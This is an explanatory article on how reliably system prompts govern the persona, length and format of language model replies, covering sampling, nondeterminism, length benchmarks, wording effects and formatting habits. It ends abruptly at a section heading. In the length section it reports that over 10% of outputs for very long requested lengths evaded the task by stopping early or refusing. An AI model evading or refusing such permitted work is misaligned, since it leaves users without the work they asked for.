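# How reliably system prompts control the persona, length and format of language model responses

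## What does a zero-shot system prompt do, and why is obedience a matter of probability?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set how a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, should behave throughout. A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually writes one to describe the model's persona (its character, tone and manner) and the length and format of its replies. Customers normally don't see it. System messages arrived with ChatGPT in 2022 and are now standard across deployed models, according to *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026). They can be very short. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, advises giving the model a role and notes that even one sentence makes a difference. A sample in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* covers audience, length and format in four sentences, including "Keep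 the answer under 400 words."

Take a bicycle shop that runs a support assistant on its website. The owner writes:

> You are the support assistant of a bicycle shop. Be calm and plain-spoken. Answer in at most 80 words. Do not use bullet points. End with one question.

This is a zero-shot prompt because it describes the wanted reply without giving an example. If the owner pasted in a few good replies for the assistant to imitate, the prompt would be few-shot. Anthropic calls such examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone, but warns that a model can also pick up unintended patterns from them. A description is shorter and easier to write, so many developers start with one, and a good number never add examples.

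The assistant will usually follow the owner's instructions. Because of how the model produces text, a customer will occasionally get a bulleted list or a 95-word reply despite those instructions.

### From instruction to token

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, its input is a single sequence containing the system prompt, the user messages, its earlier replies and what it has written so far of the current reply. Markers show where each message begins.

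*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model scores the candidates for the next token. The model condenses the whole sequence into a list of numbers, h. It then compares h with a stored list, w, for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, z = w·h + b, where b is a fixed adjustment for that token. Because the stored numbers do not change after training, the system prompt can affect the reply only by changing h, which raises some scores and lowers others.

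A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal work through a support agent with four possible next moves, which they score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
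|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Finally, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts again. At temperature 1.0, the agent looks up the order about two times in three and denies the request about one time in fifty.

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves odds of exp((z(i) − z(j))/T). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is starting a new line and the choice is between a bullet mark and an ordinary word. Without the owner's ban, the bullet scores 2 points higher, so at temperature 1.0 it comes up 88% of the time. The ban lowers its score by 6, so it trails by 4 points and comes up 1.8% of the time. That is a large effect for five words, but no score the prompt can produce removes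 a token from the draw, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods exclude tokens by rank, regardless of whether they break the developer's rules. The bullet with a 1.8% probability is excluded if p is 0.95 but kept if p is 0.99. To give every bullet a probability of zero, a developer needs something outside the prompt, such as constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a formal rule.

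Small chances also add up over a reply. If a forbidden token had one chance in a thousand of appearing at each of 100 independent steps, 9.5% of replies would contain it. In practice, the risk is concentrated at a few points, such as the line break after "Try the following:". But a slip there affects the rest of the reply, because the first bullet becomes part of the sequence the model uses to score the next line. This also applies to models that reason before they reply because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the reasoning is itself a series of tokens.

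Experimental evidence supports the idea that a prompt shifts the model's scores. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes a method that computes the scores twice, under the developer's system prompt and under a default one, and then amplifies the difference. This raised results by up to 8.5 points on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. The gain suggests that the plain prompt already shifted the scores in the right direction, but sometimes not far enough.

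### Why the model heeds the prompt at all

After its first stage of training, on vast amounts of text, a model only continues text. Given the bicycle shop's five sentences, it might well write a sixth instruction. Post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and acquires its default manner, makes a compliant reply the likely continuation. It can also teach the model whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the intended chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority and the higher level prevails when they conflict. If a customer asks for a bulleted list and the shop has banned them, the model should follow the shop's instruction. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* notes that without training in instruction priority, users can easily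 persuade a model to break its rules.

All of this is learned tendency, and an ordinary model has no separate component that checks its draft against the owner's five sentences. OpenAI acknowledges that real use contains a long tail of situations that no training process can cover, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) makes the related point that models follow system prompts only implicitly, by picking up on their context, and that this can fall short when a prompt is complex.

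Post-training also makes some system prompts harder to follow. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* observes that it leaves models strongly inclined to be articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating, and that these inclinations are hard to override with instructions. The bicycle shop's "calm and plain-spoken" persona is close to how most assistants behave unprompted. A gruff mechanic who admits to knowing nothing about electric bikes would be harder to maintain.

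### Why replies differ

The simplest reason is that the model's tokens are drawn at random, so the same customer message, sent twice, can get a reply of 74 words and then one of 83. The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero. Token scores are normally divided by the temperature, and dividing by zero is impossible, so in practice the system skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time.

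Setting the temperature to zero should make repeated runs identical, but on commercial services it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

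The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One customer's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. The lab rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this approach into SGLang, a program for running models on your own hardware. A shop that rents its model from a provider cannot make that change.

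The rounding matters less for the owner's purposes than it sounds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So a bullet with a 1.8% chance will stay at roughly 1.8%, but the wording can change, and perhaps the length with it.

The bigger problem with temperature zero is that it makes replies repeatable but not necessarily obedient. In the invented example, if the ban had lowered the bullet's score by only 1 point, the bullet would still have led by 1. It would then appear 73% of the time at temperature 1.0 and every time at temperature zero. The setting is also going away. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes a notice from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

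Customers' requests also vary, whatever the temperature setting. A model is far more likely to break the ban on bullets when a customer wants the eleven steps for bleeding a hydraulic brake than when one asks about opening hours. Even small differences between requests matter. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a group of ten close variants for each of the 541 test prompts in IFEval by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement or altering a detail such as the word count. A model passed a group only if it passed all ten prompts. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models they tested, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%.

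That figure implies that the failures cluster, because only 66% of the groups would pass if each of the ten prompts had an independent 95.9% chance of success. Some requests are unreliable in most of their versions, while others rarely fail. These tests put the instructions in the user's message, so the exact numbers may not carry over to system prompts, but there is no obvious reason why the clustering would not.

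The model itself also changes. Providers offer dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which do not change, and aliases such as gpt-4o, which they can point at a newer version at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that an application using an alias can start behaving differently even though nobody has edited its code. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while the model starts to fail individual cases it used to get right, and that no single signal predicted which ones. Its tests covered tasks such as mathematics and code. For format, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a drop in compliance after an update among the symptoms developers should watch for.

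A prompt can also work worse on a new model because the model follows it *too well*. Anthropic's guide includes a long sample instruction against excessive bullet points, with a warning that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the same instruction can remove structure that the content needs. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) shows that Anthropic adjusted for this in its own chat product. The Fable 5 prompt told the model to keep reports and explanations free of bullets unless the person asked for a list, while the 5.1 prompt allows them wherever they help with clarity. Staying on a dated snapshot delays this problem, but providers retire old models, so the shop will eventually have to move and test its prompt again.

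### What a program can check

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Each requirement in the owner's prompt is a constraint, and constraints differ in who can judge whether a response meets them.

| Constraint | Who can decide | What is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | A program that counts | Whether "e-bike" is one word or two |
| No bullet points | A program that looks for lines opening with a bullet mark | Lists in disguise |
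| End with one question | A program that finds a single question mark, at the very end | Whether the question is worth asking |
| Calm and plain-spoken | A person or another model | Nearly everything |

A verifier is a program that applies fixed rules like these. IFEval uses only constraints that a verifier can check, of which it has 25 types. No such rule exists for tone, so developers use human raters or an LLM judge, a language model that rates responses. The judge also responds to a prompt, so its ratings can vary for the reasons above.

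Even an instruction that is easy to check can miss part of what the owner wanted. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. A verifier would pass those replies, but the owner who banned bullets presumably wanted something that reads like a person talking, and checking for that takes judgement.

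### A high average and a guarantee

The compliance rate is the share of responses that satisfy a constraint. If the assistant stays within 80 words in 98% of its replies, it is reliable enough for one customer on one afternoon, but over 10,000 replies it will break the limit about 200 times.

An owner can easily miss a 2% failure rate in testing. If replies fail independently, an owner who tries 50 messages before launch has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. The overall rate also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated among certain customers. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 customers ask for step-by-step repairs and 200 of them get a bulleted list, while nobody else does. Compliance with the ban on bullets is still 98% overall, but only one third among the customers who ask for repairs.

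No prompt wording can guarantee that a response which breaks the constraint will never reach the customer, because wording only changes the odds. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A bicycle shop could tolerate 200 replies that run a little long, but not 200 refunds that nobody approved. Anthropic's guide provides system-prompt text for assistants that handle payments, but notes that the text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". It recommends having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

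## How closely do models keep to a requested length?

The 80-word limit is one of the easiest of the bicycle shop's instructions to check, because a program can count the words. Such tests show that models often get close to a requested length but frequently miss the exact number. How far they miss depends on the length requested and, more than one might expect, on the wording of the request.

### Exact counts in very short answers

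Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave thirteen models 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, and required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered each request three times. A program counted words by splitting the whole visible output at spaces, so headings and openings such as "Here is the answer" counted too. Two Gemini models wrote about three words whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the experiment collected their replies, and the main results exclude them.

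When told to "Answer using exactly N words", the other eleven models used exactly N words 49.5% of the time. The average error was 0.71 words counting exact answers as zero, or about 1.4 words per miss. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 82.3%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for Mistral Small.

Models do much better when the length can vary slightly. In a version of the test that accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time. The same six had averaged about 47% on exact counts.

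These answers are very short, though. One extra word is a 20% error in a five-word reply and about 1% in an 80-word reply, so the results are weak evidence of how close the shop's assistant would get to 80. Zhan and colleagues also used no system prompt. They turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which probably made it less accurate, since a model that reasons first can draft a five-word answer and count the words.

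### The same number in different words

Zhan and colleagues then changed only the wording of the instruction. The ten wordings below come from two runs, in which the plain version scored 49.5% and 49.2%.

| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
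| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

People read these sentences as equivalent. Five annotators judged six of the wordings, and at least 90% of their judgments on each were that it required exactly N words. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but it still scored 12 points below the plain version.

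Negatives do not seem to explain the lower scores. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction, despite its double negative. In a further test on nine models, the plain wording scored 54.9% and a longer positive sentence scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is also positive but puts the number at the end, scored only 36.7%.

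Wordings seem to score higher the more they keep of the ordinary phrase "exactly N words". The three in the table that contain the whole phrase scored between 46.9% and 50.1%. Those with "N words" but without "exactly" scored between 34.0% and 40.8%, and those that end on a bare number scored between 18.7% and 28.9%. The nine-model test fits this pattern. But the wordings differ in several ways at once, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't yet show what causes the differences in score.

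Wording also affects compliance with other countable instructions. When six models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% under the plain wording to 44.3% under an "avoid" wording, mostly because the models left the keyword out. For the range of 8 to 12 words, compliance was about 9 points lower under the "avoid" wording.

The "avoid" wording does not always hurt. In a test with JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, six models had to return a fixed set of fields and nothing around the JSON. They succeeded 13.1% of the time under the plain wording and 20.6% under the "avoid" wording, and nearly all the failures were outputs that a program could not parse. GPT-4o mini accounts for the whole gain. It rose from 7% to 55%, while DeepSeek Chat got worse and two Claude models scored zero under every wording.

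A model's score for following length instructions depends partly on how the instruction is worded, and the wording can even change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. The same change in wording can also affect one model much more than another. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.7% to 4.7% but barely changed that of Opus 4.8. Putting the number last lowered Opus 4.8's score from 80.7% to 35.7%.

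### Hundreds and thousands of words

An exact match is too much to expect in longer answers, so researchers measure how far the model is from the requested length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models from early 2025 on 360 tasks, ranging from answering questions to writing fiction. It set ten lengths for each task, from 16 to 8,192 words, and phrased each length in three ways: exactly N, at most N and at least N.

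Their score is based on the relative error, d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length. For exact targets, the score is 100·exp(5d) if the answer is too short and 100·exp(−2d) if it is too long. An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. The formula penalizes long answers less because users can delete extra text.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best on exact targets, with an average score of 75.4 and an average error of 13%. Most of the others scored below 60. Scores fell as targets got longer. While o3-mini stayed above 80 for targets up to 128 words and above 70 up to 2,048, no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more.

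Those models are now old, but newer ones still miss long targets by a wide margin. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) generated more than 51,000 stories to compare machine fiction with human fiction. Each prompt asked for "approximately N words", and half of the targets lay between 3,000 and 7,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the target in 38.4% of its stories, and the other four models did so in 9.6% to 19.4% of theirs.

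Three of them, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote about half of what the prompts requested. The smallest output limit in the experiment was 65,536 tokens, so they had plenty of room to write more. GPT-5.4's typical story was off by 40%, but its average length of 6,651 words was close to the average target of 6,242 because stories that were far too long offset those that were far too short.

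The most current evidence concerns an upper limit. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave twenty models a packet of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. The prompt warned that graders would never see anything past that point. Even so, 289 of the 660 briefs, or 44%, ran over. The spread between models is enormous:

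| Model | Average words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 17 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Seven of the twenty models never broke the limit. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so natural brevity doesn't fully explain the result. With the limit, it wrote between 2,146 and 2,504 words every time, comfortably within it. The two GPT-5.6 variants scored almost the same for content, but one always kept to the limit and the other broke it more than half the time. A model's skill at the task therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it will keep to a requested length.

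This was a hard setting for a length limit. The same prompt listed twelve topics to cover and told the model to be thorough, and the limit came before documents of up to 243,000 characters. A support assistant with an 80-word limit has an easier job. Even so, a limit in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a strong recent model will keep to it.

### Does reasoning first help?

A model that reasons before it answers can write a draft, count the words and try again if it misses the requested length. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in its reasoning. It helped somewhat with short answers but failed with long ones, where a full draft and count would itself take thousands of words.

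Reasoning did not consistently improve LIFEBench scores, even though o3-mini, a reasoning model, ranked first. LIFEBench tested several models both with and without reasoning. On exact length targets, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 55.4 to 61.3 and Qwen3-235B's from 52.1 to 57.7, made no real difference to Qwen3-32B's, and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0.

The MA-Bench results also suggest that more reasoning doesn't make a model keep to a length limit it otherwise exceeds. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded 3,000 words on all 30 briefs, whether reasoning effort was low, medium or high. A reasoning model can check the length of its response, but it won't necessarily do this unless it has been trained to check routinely.

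### Why models miss the target

People set length limits in words, but models write in tokens, and some words take more tokens than others. "Chain" is probably a single token and "derailleur" several, so an 80-word reply about gears takes more tokens than one about opening hours. This mismatch adds noise to any internal estimate of length. *Length Value Model* (2026) avoids this problem by converting the LIFEBench targets into each model's own tokens, but the resulting scores are not comparable with the originals, so they don't show how much of the error the mismatch causes.

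Tokenization can't fully explain these errors. In one of Zhan's harder wordings, GPT-4o mini was asked to give the capital of France in five words and wrote "The capital of France is Paris," which has six. Each of those words is common enough that it is probably a single token. The more likely cause is that the sentence is such a natural answer that a five-word alternative has a much lower probability.

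**Models have no reliable running count.** Unlike a word processor, a language model has no counter that adds one for each word. When Zhang and colleagues told models to state the length of what they had just written, the counts were often wrong. They tended to be too low when a model had overshot a short limit and too high when it had fallen short of a long one. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, repeated the number in the instruction.

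Models have some information about the length of their replies but make poor use of it when they write. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained simple statistical probes to read the length of a reply from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations. At the last token of a reply, the length was readable from the second layer onwards. Training several small models to count the words in a text barely changed how well they followed length instructions. On LIFEBench, one model's score went from 46.0 to 46.8 and another's from 40.9 to 40.7. Larger gains came only when the training also rewarded replies of the right length.

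Software outside the model can also do the counting. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes a system that pauses after each sentence and inserts the current length into the text. The model is first trained to use this figure. The pauses disrupt the batching that lets a server handle many requests at once, so the method could be slow at large scale.

**Keeping to a requested length requires planning.** A model writes its visible reply in order and cannot go back to shorten an earlier sentence. Suppose the shop's assistant has used 70 of its 80 words and still has to explain two repair steps and ask a closing question. It must now exceed the limit or leave something out. To avoid this, it would have had to choose a more concise explanation at the start.

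Models do some planning of this kind. The LARFT probes could partly predict a reply's final length from the model's state at the first token, but only in about the tenth layer and later. A rough plan that is good enough for an 80-word reply may be much too vague for one of 8,000 words. When LIFEBench requested that length, more than 10% of outputs evaded the task, for example by stopping early or refusing. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found a similar decline in older models, which were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens and fell short beyond that.

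Training on long texts explains some of this. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, which was trained to write them, kept to its targets in that study up to 100,000 tokens. In LIFEBench, however, its average error on exact targets was 102%, so learning to write long texts had not taught it to match a requested length. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so the model must have written far too much on some of the tasks.

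**Training has favoured longer answers.** In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people prefer longer responses, perhaps because they look more thorough, the language model learns to write longer ones. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal and colleagues, showed that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from such training.

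Researchers have since tried to remove the bias. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues published a version of AlpacaEval, a popular automatic comparison of chatbots, that estimates which response would win if both were equally long. Other work, such as LARFT, puts length directly into the training reward.

The bias persists. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested 57 models on prompts for which a short reply is ideal. Excess length rose slightly with release date (correlation 0.21), though models varied a great deal. Models did particularly badly on vague messages. Some that answered factual questions in almost the minimum number of words responded to an unclear message with paragraphs of guesses, when a short clarifying question would have been enough. A customer who writes "my bike is making a noise" is likely to get a similar response.

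Evaluations can still reward length for good reasons. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit, the correlation between a model's average length and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70, because longer briefs could cover more of the points graders were looking for. A company that tunes its model to score well on tests without a length limit will tend to get a wordy model.

This bias explains overlong chat replies better than it explains stories that reach only half the requested length. Together, the tests suggest that models drift towards their usual lengths, writing too much when asked for a short response and too little when asked for a very long one.

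### What the settings do

Developers can also change length through settings outside the prompt. The bluntest is a token cap, which ends generation after a fixed number of tokens. The cap is not part of the model's input, so it does not make the writing more concise. A reply that reaches the cap stops there, even in mid-sentence.

For the bicycle shop, a cap of 80 tokens would in practice keep every reply within 80 words. But an English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, so the cap would also cut off ordinary replies at around 60 words, usually before the closing question. A cap of 110 tokens would let more replies finish, though some could then exceed 80 words.

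With a reasoning model the result can be worse, because the cap may also cover the reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run of Qwen3-8B with a total cap of 256 tokens, in which the model used all 256 on reasoning every time and produced no answer. The paper advises raising the cap until almost no outputs reach it. At that level the cap helps limit runaway costs and has little effect on ordinary replies.

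An effort setting mainly controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that lowering effort can reduce the model's thinking without reliably shortening its visible reply. In MA-Bench, the effect of effort on length varied by model. Going from low to high effort increased GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from 24 tokens to 3,533 but lengthened its briefs only from 2,260 words to 2,375. The same change lengthened Claude Sonnet 5's briefs by nearly half, from 1,584 words to 2,321. A developer who raises effort to get better answers should therefore measure the length again.

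In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a parameter, text.verbosity, that adjusts the length of the visible text. The default is medium, and developers can lower it for more concise responses. The parameter sets a general preference, not a numerical limit, and OpenAI recommends also describing the desired output in the prompt. For a shop with a firm limit of 80 words, low verbosity would shorten the typical reply, but some replies could still be too long.

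### Which kind of limit to ask for

An exact count is the hardest length request to satisfy, and people seldom need one. A range is easier. Across Zhan's six models, success rose from about 47% with exact counts to 89.4% with ranges. An upper limit can be easier still, because every shorter answer also meets it. In LIFEBench, GPT-4o scored 49.1 on exact targets, 72.6 on minimums and 97.0 on maximums.

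That high score depends on the task. A maximum is easy to respect when the natural answer is shorter than the limit, but it can be hard when the answer is longer, as MA-Bench shows. For the shop, 80 words is plenty for giving opening hours but very tight for explaining how to bleed a hydraulic brake. Responses also lose content under a tight limit. GPT-6 Astra's briefs scored 0.485 with the limit and 0.562 without it, although none of them was cut off. Anthropic found a similar trade-off when it tried word limits in its coding tool, Claude Code.

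A developer can also use a program to search for a better prompt. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits prompts one idea at a time and learns plain-language rules about which kinds of edit bring a model closer to a goal. One goal was keeping to a word count, and others involved mathematics and image generation. Across these tasks, edits guided by the rules succeeded on average 1.86 times as often as edits made without them.

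"Be brief" sets no number, so a verifier cannot check whether a reply complies. But it lets the length vary with the question, which suits a shop whose customers ask about both opening hours and brakes. Anthropic says that a short instruction of this kind is effective with Claude Opus 5, whose replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. If the system prompt is long, Anthropic recommends adding a reminder near the end. Documents that the model saves as files also tend to be long, and they need their own instruction.

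An owner who needs replies to stay within a word limit can combine the two approaches and leave a margin. In an invented example, an assistant's replies average 70 words and their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about 16% exceed 80 words. If the prompt asks for at most 70 words instead of 80 and the average drops to 60, only about 2% will exceed 80. The models that never exceeded MA-Bench's 3,000-word limit left a similar margin without being told to, averaging between 1,663 and 2,416 words. If even 2% is too many, a program has to count the words and request another reply when one is too long.

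## Why do instructions about format and style usually work but sometimes fail?

A model can usually follow the bicycle shop's ban on bullet points more easily than the 80-word limit, probably because the ban doesn't require counting. When a model breaks the ban, the most likely reason is that it has a strong habit of using bullet points.

### Where the habits come from

Chat models tend to format their replies in Markdown, which marks headings with number signs, bullets with hyphens and bold text with double asterisks. They first pick it up from their training text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) points out that GitHub and Stack Exchange, two large sources of such text, both use Markdown. Freeburg also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training, and its essays, about 8,200 words in all, contained 28 headings, bullets and similar features.

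Post-training adds its own habits, because the preferences that favour long answers also favour formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 tend to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. But post-training can also weaken a habit. The post-trained version of the same Llama model used only 5 Markdown features in about 9,200 words.

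Models also tend to open with phrases such as "Here is the requested summary". Developers used to prevent this by writing the first words of the reply themselves and letting the model continue. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer support that, so Anthropic recommends instructing the model to respond without preamble. It also suggests using a program to remove the occasional preamble that still appears.

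### When the habit wins

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and use no Markdown. Without the instruction, ten of the twelve used at least some Markdown. With it, eleven used none, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used about one Markdown feature per 1,000 words. Compliance was very good, but the instruction suited the task, since people normally write essays in prose. A ban on lists is harder to follow when a customer wants eleven repair steps.

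Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured what happens as the habit gets stronger. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with one obvious single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Rana first measured P0, the probability that the model would give that word when free to do so. Each prompt then gained a ban on the word, and the model answered it 16 times. When P0 was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. When P0 was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. The curve that best fits all 40,000 answers is

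p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76·P0))

which rises from about 5% when the model would never have used the word to about 45% when it always would have.

How likely a bullet was without the ban explains part of this. Suppose a ban always lowers a bullet's score by 6 points, as in the earlier invented example. A bullet that would have appeared 50% of the time then appears 0.25% of the time, but one that would have appeared 99.9% of the time still appears 71% of the time.

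The same ban also lowers the forbidden word's probability much more for some prompts than for others. Among prompts with a P0 of 0.8 or more, Rana's ban cut the average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 where it worked, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 where it failed. Part of that gap comes from Rana's definition of failure, which counts a prompt as failed if the model's top-scoring answer still contained the word. Still, P0 predicts the average failure rate much better than it predicts whether a particular prompt will fail.

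These failure rates are probably too pessimistic for format instructions, because a model can nearly always replace a bullet with a sentence, whereas the question has no good one-word answer except "Paris". *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested a ban that leaves more alternatives. Two open models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word in at most 30 words without using a list of related words or anything derived from them. Gemma 3 4B avoided the listed words in 34.0% of its descriptions without seeing the list and in 91.2% after seeing it. With its reasoning turned off, gpt-oss-20b went from 24.7% to 72.2%. With reasoning on, it reached 97.4%, and its remaining failures were all derived forms of the listed words.

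### The em dash

ChatGPT used the em dash, the long dash that can replace a comma or a colon, so often that many readers came to treat it as a sign of machine writing. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT ignored instructions to stop. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions (standing preferences that apply to every conversation), ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that some users replied with examples of ChatGPT still using them. It adds that OpenAI had not changed the default, so people who gave no instruction would keep getting em dashes.

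Freeburg's measurements from early 2026 separate the default from the effect of a general instruction and of an explicit ban. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Model | No instruction | No Markdown | No Markdown, and "Do not use em dashes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

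Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 therefore used more em dashes when explicitly told not to use them than these essays did on average.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both used em dashes heavily by default, but only Claude stopped when instructed to. An instruction can therefore override a strong default, but models differ in how much an instruction changes their behavior. GPT-5.4's zero is less impressive because it rarely used em dashes without the instruction. OpenAI seems to have lowered the default at some point as well as improving how well its models follow instructions. A lower default also helps the many users who never write an instruction.

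The middle column shows the risk of relying on a general instruction to write prose without Markdown. A model can follow that instruction and still use em dashes, because they are ordinary punctuation. Claude mostly dropped them anyway, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept more than half of theirs. An owner who dislikes em dashes should mention them explicitly in the instruction.

Even a score of zero doesn't guarantee that a model will always comply, because Freeburg tested only ten essays per condition and could easily have missed an occasional failure. The count covered only the em dash character, so a model that switched to double hyphens could also score zero. Freeburg put all the instructions in the user's message and used no system prompt. In a smaller test with 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 did worse, with 6.97 em dashes per 1,000 words under the explicit ban, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed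 at zero.

Nobody has established why models use so many em dashes. Freeburg theorizes that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash is the only such mark prose allows. Other theories are that the habit comes from nineteenth-century books in the training text, or from raters rewarding prose that sounds educated. Freeburg's data suggest that it comes mainly from post-training. The Llama model without post-training used only 4 em dashes in about 8,200 words, far below the human average. But Llama's post-trained versions used none, so these results don't explain how other models acquired the habit.

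### The right answer in the wrong form

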